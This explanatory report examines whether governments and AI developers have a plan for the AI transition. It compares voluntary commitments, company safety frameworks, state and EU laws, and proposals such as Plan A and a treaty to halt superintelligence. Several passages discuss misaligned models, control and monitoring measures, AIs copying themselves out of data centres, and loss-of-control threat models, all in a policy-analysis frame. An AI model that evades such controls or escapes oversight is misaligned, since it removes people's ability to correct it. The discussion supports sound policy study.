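# Whether the world has a plan for the AI transition, and how far voluntary commitments by AI developers stand in for one

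## What would count as a plan, and what a voluntary commitment is

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work that now needs human experts, together with the social and political change that follows. Besides replacing workers, software that can do the work of engineers and scientists can help build better software or break into computer networks, and whoever controls the most of it gains power over everyone else. Nobody knows when the transition will come or how long it will take. The arrangements that governments and companies have made for it so far are mostly promises by the companies that build the systems. Many people, including some at those companies, complain that these promises do not amount to a plan.

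### Why the transition may be near

The case for expecting the AI transition soon rests largely on developers' use of their models to help build the next ones. If that loop speeds up enough (recursive self-improvement), progress could outrun any forecast drawn from past years. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, compared with under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates in *Research acceleration* that in October its agents (models that work through a task on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The agents did far better at monitoring training runs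 (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%), and OpenAI holds that humans remain central to the work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, investigated Anthropic up close and concluded that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times). It thinks that AI's own research work probably explains most of the gain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and, by what he calls a naive extrapolation, arrives at full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, so outsiders cannot judge how far to trust that extrapolation.

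### Five questions for any plan

A goal alone is not a plan, and neither is a list of sensible measures. Someone who picks up a plan should be able to find in it the answers to five questions:

1. What outcome do its authors want?
2. Which steps lead there, and what happens if the steps fail?
3. What event or measurement triggers each step?
4. Who has the authority to take it?
5. How can others check that it happened and that it worked?

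The British government's 2011 influenza pandemic strategy shows what answers to the five questions look like. It aimed to limit illness and death, limit the damage to society and the economy, and keep the public's trust. It set out stages from detection to recovery, with indicators for moving between them. The first patients in the country with the new virus would end the detection stage, and sustained spread in the community would start the treatment stage. The Department of Health was to lead the response, and a 2004 Act already gave councils and health bodies duties in an emergency. As a check, officials rehearsed a severe outbreak in October 2016 and found the country unready, but the government published that finding only in 2020. By then a coronavirus had arrived, and the strategy, which was built around flu, fitted it badly. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the United Kingdom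 had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The five questions therefore test only whether a plan exists, and a poor plan can pass.

Some of the questions are harder for AI than for flu. A laboratory can confirm a new virus within days, whereas no agreed test marks the start of the AI transition, and the companies with the most to gain or lose do much of the measuring. Authority is also a problem, because a company can stop its own training runs but not a rival's, and a government's orders apply only within its borders. The six governments and ten companies that signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in November accepted that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone.

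The word "plan" in a document's title also doesn't settle whether it is one. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has the main title *Winning the Race*. In *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the law firm Akin Gump described it as a roadmap for keeping the United States in the lead in AI. The firm also reported that officials expected to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months. A stated aim and a rough timetable partly answer the first two questions, but a reader would still need to look for answers to the other three.

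### Who makes the promises

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Such promises are part of self-regulation, in which companies set, apply and enforce their own rules, individually or as an industry. A common example is the safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it does when it finds them.

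Most of the promises that matter come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. The leader of that group changes quickly. Late in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of model performance, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Lawmakers need a threshold that doesn't change from week to week, so they tend to use the amount of computation that goes into training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. A company that found a way to train with far less computation could match the most capable models while staying below that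 threshold.

### A promise, a house rule and a legal duty

A company can follow the same practice under a rule it wrote for itself, a promise it made to a government, or a law. Safety frameworks have by now existed under all three.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. No law required either document. A company that writes such a policy can change it without outside approval.

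In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a group of companies promised governments that each would publish a framework. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the signatories, including more that officials had added by February 2025. A company cannot quietly edit a text it shares with a dozen others and several governments. It can ignore the text, but it would then have to answer to ministers and journalists. The promise alone is not legally enforceable, although other laws, such as those against deceiving customers, may still apply.

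A legal duty followed in January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act began requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam sets out in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Outsiders today cannot tell from a framework's text which of these pressures produced it, or whether the company would have published it without them, so it is hard to measure what any promise achieved.

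Legal requirements can also become voluntary again. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that set up a federal review of frontier models before release, but let companies choose whether to take part. For developers, this fell short of the full circle that PPC Land, a trade news site, called it, because the earlier reporting had been mandatory. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the new order, and that OpenAI's head of global affairs said safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions".

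On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*), so the title does not refer specifically to machines that surpass humans. A president's signature does not by itself create a legal duty for the companies that sign with him. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that the companies understood "that they have to self-police", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Joe Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also describes the American approach as self-regulatory, and gives the document a second title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

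The Accord is more than pure self-policing, because each company takes on an external auditor to check whether its controls work, though the company chooses and hires that auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that officials and the signatories agreed to on 3 December: an auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. These dates make the commitments much easier to check, but the commitments are still not law. The signatories said only that "over time, it may make sense" to codify the measures.

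The Paris Call mixes the categories further because both governments and companies signed it. The signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, according to the text reproduced in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). This is a voluntary promise to follow official rules, and it requires no more of a company than the rules in force where it operates. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how the commitments will be enforced. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

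### Where the law stood in December 2026

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut has a narrower law, which Tam describes as covering internal risk reports and whistleblower protection.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of 2 December, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The White House (2026) has proposed a National Policy Framework, and Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, is rewriting that bill. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, her new version would leave stricter state laws in place, and she may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

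The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. The EU attached a voluntary code of practice to the Act, and developers may sign the code to show that they meet their legal duties. The Group of Seven industrial democracies (G7) issued its own voluntary code in 2023 through its Hiroshima process.

| Date | Instrument | Kind | Issued or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments: eight promises, from seven companies at first and 16 in the end | Promise to a government | Biden administration |
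| 19 September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Company's own rule | Anthropic |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Voluntary code from governments | G7 |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers | Legal duty | White House |
| 18 December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, first version | Company's own rule | OpenAI |
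| 17 May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework, first version | Company's own rule | Google DeepMind |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul commitments) | Promise to governments | UK government |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force; duties for general-purpose models start a year later | Legal duty | European Union |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | End of a legal duty | PPC Land |
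| 10 July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code tied to a law | European Union |
| 23 July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | Government policy | Akin Gump |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Order to federal agencies | Broadband Breakfast |
| January 2026 | California's frontier AI act takes effect | Legal duty | Tam |
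| 20 March 2026 | National Policy Framework for AI | Proposal to Congress | Broadband Breakfast |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on review of frontier models before release | Voluntary federal scheme | PPC Land |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Bill | Broadband Breakfast |
| By October 2026 | Illinois enacts a frontier AI law; yearly independent audits begin in 2028 | Legal duty | AEI and Tam |
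| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Promise to a government | NEPM |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Joint promise by governments and companies | Élysée |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and signatories set dates for steps under the Accord | Timetable for a promise | CNA |
| January 2027 (scheduled) | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Legal duty | Tam |

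## The argument that nobody has a plan, and the answers to it

People who complain that nobody has a plan for the AI transition generally know about these laws and promises. They object that the measures do not add up to a course of action. The blogger Scott Alexander put it bluntly in *Introducing Plan A* (2026): "nobody has a plan for if this AI thing turns out to be real." The suggestions he hears are to regulate a little more, to regulate a little less, or to react to things as they come up, and he thinks that none of them will be enough. His argument has four premises:

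1. The transition may be fast. Alexander thinks an ordinary world could give way within a year or two to one under the control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.
2. If it is fast, governments and companies that wait for problems before they act will act too late.
3. To act in advance, they need a stated goal and steps that lead to it.
4. Nobody with the authority to take such steps has stated the goal and the steps.

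If all four premises hold, the world is unprepared for a fast transition. The "may" in premise 1 is enough, because governments write flu plans without expecting a pandemic next winter. The mention of authority in premise 4 also matters, because Alexander wrote this while introducing a plan by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters with no power to carry it out.

Alexander also has a reason for premise 3 that doesn't depend on speed. He argues that people need to know what they are aiming for even to regulate or react, and that most can't picture what AI going well would look like. A slow transition would give people more time to find an aim, but they would still have to find one. He doesn't press this point, though, and near the end he concedes that if AI brings only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

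### What the safety index found

Twice a year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks outside experts to grade AI companies on safety. Part of this grading tests premise 4. In the July 2025 edition, one reviewer wrote that "none of the companies has anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for the human-level systems they were racing to build. Hardin (2025) listed the seven companies covered in the institute's press release. None scored above a D for existential safety, meaning readiness for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. Kulp (2025) reported that eight companies received only Ds and Fs in the same category in December 2025.

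The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July and covers nine companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ for existential safety, and Google DeepMind received a D. The other six (Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) received an F. According to the institute's summary, no company scored above C- in this category, but the highest grade in its table is D+.

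The institute's staff looked for a technical programme for keeping superhuman systems under control and clear criteria for halting development. They also wanted each company to explain how it would govern such systems once it had them, including how it would stop insiders from using them to seize political power. They found no explicit public strategy of this kind at any of the nine companies, though Z.ai told them that it has one it has not published. No company had published a numerical limit on the risk that its control measures fail.

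The grades are harder to interpret than the missing documents. The institute expects a company's technical programme to be highly likely to solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI soon. Nobody knows how to do that, so a company with a clear plan could still score badly. The reviewers' existing views also make the grades harder to interpret. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panellists share its fears. A company that thinks the panel is unfair could still answer the main finding by publishing its strategy.

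### The five questions, put to companies and governments

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety looks the most like a plan. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and it focuses on two possible sources of civilisation-scale harm, misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse by people, developers would test models for dangerous capabilities, restrict access to them and secure them against theft. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers would try to train the model to behave well, and would also build the system around it so that a misbehaving model could do little damage. Before releasing a model, they would have to argue either that it lacks the ability to do serious harm or that their controls would catch it.

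The authors also state that they assume today's methods will continue to work, AI will not stop at the human level, and progress will be roughly continuous but may accelerate. They do not assume any particular date. Filan (2025) discussed these assumptions in an interview with Samuel Albanie, one of the authors.

This is still a research programme, and it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a project. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it as "a starting point for vital conversations" with the rest of the industry. The company's operating rules are in a separate safety framework. In the first version of that framework, the company wrote that it "would" put development or deployment on hold. In the second, it wrote that its response "may" involve a hold, and in the third it made no such commitment. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside the company could halt a release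 independently of its executives.

OpenAI spreads its answers over several documents. It wants people to share the benefits of AGI widely and fairly, and it plans to get there by releasing progressively stronger systems and learning from each. Under its Preparedness Framework, as it stood in June 2026, OpenAI would halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" threshold until the company had specified adequate safeguards. But it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. A similar trigger for the wider transition could use measurements such as OpenAI's estimates of how much research its agents complete.

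Anthropic has been more open about not knowing how hard alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) will be. In 2023 it described an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic future, depending on that difficulty. It has since added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for reducing risk that it considers ambitious but achievable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set 2027 as a target for tools that can inspect a model's internal workings and reliably detect most problems. Anthropic also promises that when the automation of AI research reaches a trigger point, it will log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Tougher controls, such as enforcing usage rules against its own chief executive, are only recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to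 delaying development only while it believes it has a significant lead.

All three companies have the same last resort, which is to slow or pause frontier development. Future of Life Institute researchers note that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed this option within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the pause would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company has offered to stop first, and the companies have not defined what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

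Governments have more authority. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. That order applied to one product, and the broader federal policy is still the 2025 action plan and the voluntary review of new models.

The European Union has gone further on checks. Developers that sign its code of practice must document their models' risks, report them to the EU's AI Office and keep the records for at least ten years. But the code is about whether a given model's risks are acceptable, and the Future of Life Institute observes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly call for a strategy on existential risk.

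China states the goal most plainly. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, calls for AI to always remain under human control and for strict prevention of any loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. But the framework is guidance, and the institute's survey of Chinese rules lists no binding law, technical standard or draft regulation on the subject.

The table sets these answers side by side, with the company documents as they stood in June 2026.

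| Actor | Outcome wanted | Steps, and what happens if they fail | Trigger | Who can act | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AGI without severe harm to humanity | Research on misuse and misalignment; no current commitment to pause | Capability thresholds; a safety argument before release | Executives; any independent power to halt is unclear | No formal audit |
| OpenAI | Widely shared benefits from AGI | Gradual release, with layers of safeguards; looser requirements possible if a rival is careless | "Critical" threshold | Leadership, which can overrule the internal safety advisers | Published summaries; no written duty to alert an outside body |
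| Anthropic | Lower risk, whether alignment proves easy or hard | Roadmap of goals; delay only while it has a significant lead | Automation of AI research, among others | Company leadership | Risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review |
| United States | A continued American lead | Policies due within 6 to 12 months of the action plan | National security concern about a particular model | Commerce Department, through export controls | Voluntary federal review; state laws such as California's |
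| European Union | Acceptable risk from each model | Risk assessment and mitigation by developers | Grounds to doubt an earlier risk judgement | AI Office | Reports to the AI Office; records for ten years |
| China | AI always under human control | Guidance only | None in the guidance cited | Central government | No binding duty specific to loss of control |

The table contains most of the parts a plan needs, but no single row has them all. The companies have the most detailed technical steps, but can apply them only to themselves. The EU can demand evidence from developers but has not described the transition it wants, while China has named an outcome without the steps to reach it. Premise 4 therefore holds in the sense that nobody has put the parts together, although people have thought about the problem.

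### Whether the transition will be fast

Many critics reject premise 1 of the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected responses to the AI Futures Project's proposal in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), calls disbelief in near-term superintelligence the loudest objection and in some ways the best. He quotes the writer Timothy B. Lee, who found the proposal so implausible that he didn't know where to start. Lee sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, do not. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon but admits he has not found an argument that persuades people like Lee.

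Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they accept that AI may transform the economy, but they expect this to take decades. A new AI method has to become a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to gain much from them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the difference between trying a tool and relying on it still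 matters.

Safety slows adoption further, in their account, because organisations won't hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved itself on lesser ones. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradually harder road tests. But one of their own examples is evidence against this. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. Hospitals adopted it before anyone found that it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

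The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, starting with slow diffusion. Much of the dispute depends on where the dangerous part of the transition would happen. If it happens in hospitals and factories, the brakes Narayanan and Kapoor describe should work. But an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones is both the inventor and the first customer, so it can skip most of the steps that slow diffusion. It can also skip the proving period. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the speed of progress in AI methods matters little because risks come mainly from deployment, but that reply is weaker when the deployment is inside the developer's own research department.

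They present a slow transition as the median outcome and say they cannot be certain of it. Someone can accept their median and still believe the transition may be fast, which is all premise 1 claims. To defeat the premise, they would need to show that a fast transition is too unlikely to be worth preparing for, but they decline to estimate such probabilities because they think there are no comparable past events or precise models to base them on. Their case makes the no-plan argument much less urgent but does not refute it.

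### Resilience without a destination

Narayanan and Kapoor also challenge premise 3. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about how to live in an industrial society but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They see no need to picture the world beyond the next stage of AI, so they don't share Alexander's concern that people can't visualise the end. They say governments should instead build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. That includes early warning systems, more research on risks, protection for whistleblowers and duties to report accidents. These measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal.

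Some resilience measures do depend on who is right. Wide access to powerful models, including open-weight models that anyone can download and modify, spreads the means of defence and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but it would also make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. Restricting access makes defences rely on a few gatekeepers, and such defences fail badly once a model leaks or becomes cheap to copy. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour openness for now and want policymakers to be readier to change course if AI's trajectory changes. But a government needs to know what evidence would make it change course and who would give the order. Those are two of the five questions, so resilience needs at least part of a plan.

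*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, concedes more. Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, they explain, because a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Safety then depends on whether defenders benefit more than attackers. They point out that software for finding security flaws has outperformed unaided humans for years, and that free access to it ended up helping defenders. Defenders fared worse on the early internet, when for a time 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They estimate that restricting access would help for a few months at most before openly available models caught up.

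They also admit that governments have barely begun the work. In slides on the original paper, Narayanan answered how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 essay is gloomier. Resilience requires Congress to allocate money and agencies to cooperate, and the authors call the government's record on it underwhelming. They warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in it will be forced into harsher and less effective measures. They define an intervention as more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm and if it burdens companies instead of the people who would misuse the product. The suspension of Fable 5 appears to meet both criteria.

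So they reject the kind of plan that Alexander wants and end up with a similar complaint about the people in charge. They have a good argument against a master plan that restricts AI today on the assumption that superintelligence is coming, since the restrictions would do harm even if the threat turned out not to be real. The argument is much weaker against a contingency plan, which can set out restrictions without imposing them yet, just as a flu plan can set out when to close schools without closing any.

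### Many partial plans

Another answer is that progress may be quick but won't come in one leap. OpenAI used to think of AGI as a single transformative moment and now thinks of it as continuous progress. If each system is only somewhat stronger than the last, developers can learn from one before they release the next, and reacting is not too late, contrary to premise 2. The suspension of Fable 5 gives this answer some support, since a government with legal authority over a known company needed only days to act, though the model was already public by then. Continuous progress could also speed up. Google DeepMind's researchers assume that improvement may accelerate, which would leave developers less time to learn from each model before the next.

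Others distrust any single plan because it can be wrong. Britain's flu strategy was wrong, even though it drew on far more experience than any AI strategy could. Mowshowitz quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction to the AI Futures Project's scenario was that too many unlikely things had to go right. Hobbhahn later came to think it was a good plan for a very hard problem. Tyler John had the same first reaction and still wants "more nimble plans". Narayanan and Kapoor favour several regulators, ideally competing, over one in charge of everything. Mistral similarly told Axios that it is a risk to have a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else.

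The most serious challenge to the idea that the world needs a single plan is that several regulators and developers trying different approaches can discover mistakes that a central authority would repeat everywhere. But this benefit depends on the approaches not all failing at once, and the companies have written their rules in a way that makes a common failure more likely. OpenAI's promise to halt and Anthropic's promise to delay both depend on what rivals do, so one careless competitor could weaken several safety frameworks at the same time, just when they were most needed. Partial plans could still replace a single one, but somebody would have to make sure that each stays in force when another fails, and none of the companies has the authority to do that for the others.

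## Plans that have been proposed but not adopted

Several groups outside government have written plans for steering companies and governments through the whole transition. The plans differ mainly in how much agreement they require between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project wants the two countries to slow down together and inspect each other's data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they stop. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to be lethal. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect each country to hold the other back by threatening to sabotage its projects, so their plan doesn't rely on a treaty.

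| | Plan A | Draft agreement | Superintelligence Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence in about 2040, after a decade of safety work | No superintelligence until people can build it safely, possibly for decades | No state dominates the others through AI |
| First step | A US-China deal on chips | Openness and confidence-building between governments | A credible threat of sabotage |
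| Means of checking | Auditors and monitoring devices in licensed data centres | Chip inspections, intelligence work, interviews with researchers | Each state's knowledge of its rivals' projects |
| If someone cheats | The other side destroys the cheat's newer data centres | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Sabotage, up to strikes on data centres |
| Weakest assumption | Leaders would carry out the destruction at huge cost to their own economies | Governments can stop research as well as count chips | States would notice a dangerous project in time and dare to attack it |

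### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In its announcement, the group calls the new work a recommendation, not a prediction. It is a year-by-year story running to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Without a deal, the group expects superintelligence in 2030.

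In the story, a series of frightening AI incidents convinces an American president that the government has lost control, and the president offers China a joint set of rules. China has its own fears about AI. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Neither country trusts the other, which means that the deal has to be worth signing even if the other side cheats as hard as it can. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A*:

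1. The two countries take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, so the governments can order these firms to sell to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.
2. They find the existing chips. Most sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of them.
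3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take another one or two years to get ready.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling. Both countries raise it at the same rate and at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts, and use these models to work on alignment and most other problems.

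The plan does not assume that the expert-level models are trustworthy. It would keep them in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. Around 2040, if researchers had become very confident in the models' alignment, governments would give the models the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders continued to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence would come after this handover.

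In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors and a former OpenAI researcher, gives some practical details. The first monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no world regulator. Companies would also have to publish their research methods, so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices and no company could build up a large secret lead. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that this meant "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

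Large training runs are among the easier things for governments to check. Harack (2025) concludes in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some international AI agreements are workable, but expects severe political barriers to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas, especially weapons. So even a successful Plan A might leave military uses of AI largely unchecked.

### Why the authors don't want to go slower

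Alexander thinks the deal should aim for 2040 and not 2100, mainly because it probably wouldn't last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If the countries do nothing while the agreement holds, its collapse puts them back where they started. He also worries about the wars and pandemics that advanced AI might help prevent, though he thinks this concern alone would allow a somewhat longer delay.

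The missing 1.5% of chips creates another deadline for the deal. If China hid that share, it would have about one secret chip for every 66 in audited sites. By the paper's calculation, a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal therefore doesn't have to account for every chip, but it has to produce results before the secret project catches up.

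The estimate may be optimistic. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's computing power. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China could declare the smuggled chips under a deal, and they would make up a much smaller share of the world's stock by 2030. Still, the width of the range suggests how hard it is for outsiders to count hidden chips.

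Better software would also make each hidden chip more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the hidden 1.5% could, in just under four years, do a training job that would have needed the country's entire stock of chips at the start. Their estimate of more than a decade therefore depends heavily on slowing software progress. They try to slow it by having companies improve their models mainly with more chips, which auditors can see, and less with new algorithms, which a secret project could read about under the openness rules and copy.

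### What happens if the deal breaks down

The reliance on chips also creates a danger. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of computing power to dry tinder. He estimates from Plan A's figures that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly and repeatedly improves itself, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion in 2033 would be about 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one before the deal, and one in 2040 would be about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

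The plan addresses this problem through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in a country like Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country like Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival country to keep running. If one side cheated, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centres, ideally without killing anyone. Kokotajlo aims to return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

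Davidson doubts that a government would do it. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would stop China from punishing American cheating, since China would expect to lose its own data centres in return. By then the cheat might also have copied its best models elsewhere. In the 2030s the governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, which could mean wrecking most of the economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which cost it far less.

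Davidson suggests two solutions. Governments could have reliable AI systems carry out the strikes without human approval, which would make the threat more believable but also remove the last chance to catch a false alarm. Or they could freeze the construction of data centres and let software improve slowly. If that proved wrong, they could still add chips later, whereas nobody would want to scrap data centres they had already built. But software leaks to secret projects far more easily than hardware does. Davidson leans towards starting with the second option but remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

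His figures weaken the case for Plan A most if the deal collapses early. If it collapsed in 2033, researchers would already face the 25-fold speed-up after only three years of work, whereas ten years of research by 2040 might have made even a very fast explosion safer. He adds that the plan lets China nearly catch up in computing power and fully catch up in algorithms, so a collapse could leave China better placed to win than it is today.

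### A treaty to stop

Scher and colleagues would avoid the final race by not building towards superintelligence. Their draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which the FRONTIER Act would start to regulate a developer. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so companies couldn't train another model like it, though they could keep using R1 itself.

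The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council and press other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. If a country outside the coalition started working towards superintelligence, members could move from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project.

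The agreement would also restrict research. Its authors admit this is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on chips would fail without it. If the threefold yearly improvement in efficiency continued, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so the agreement would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

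This is the hardest part to enforce. A researcher with 16 chips would break no hardware rule and would need no approval for a small training run. If a better algorithm first showed up in an experiment of that size, the inspectors would have no unusual data centre to find. The authors accept that their plan depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of computing power.

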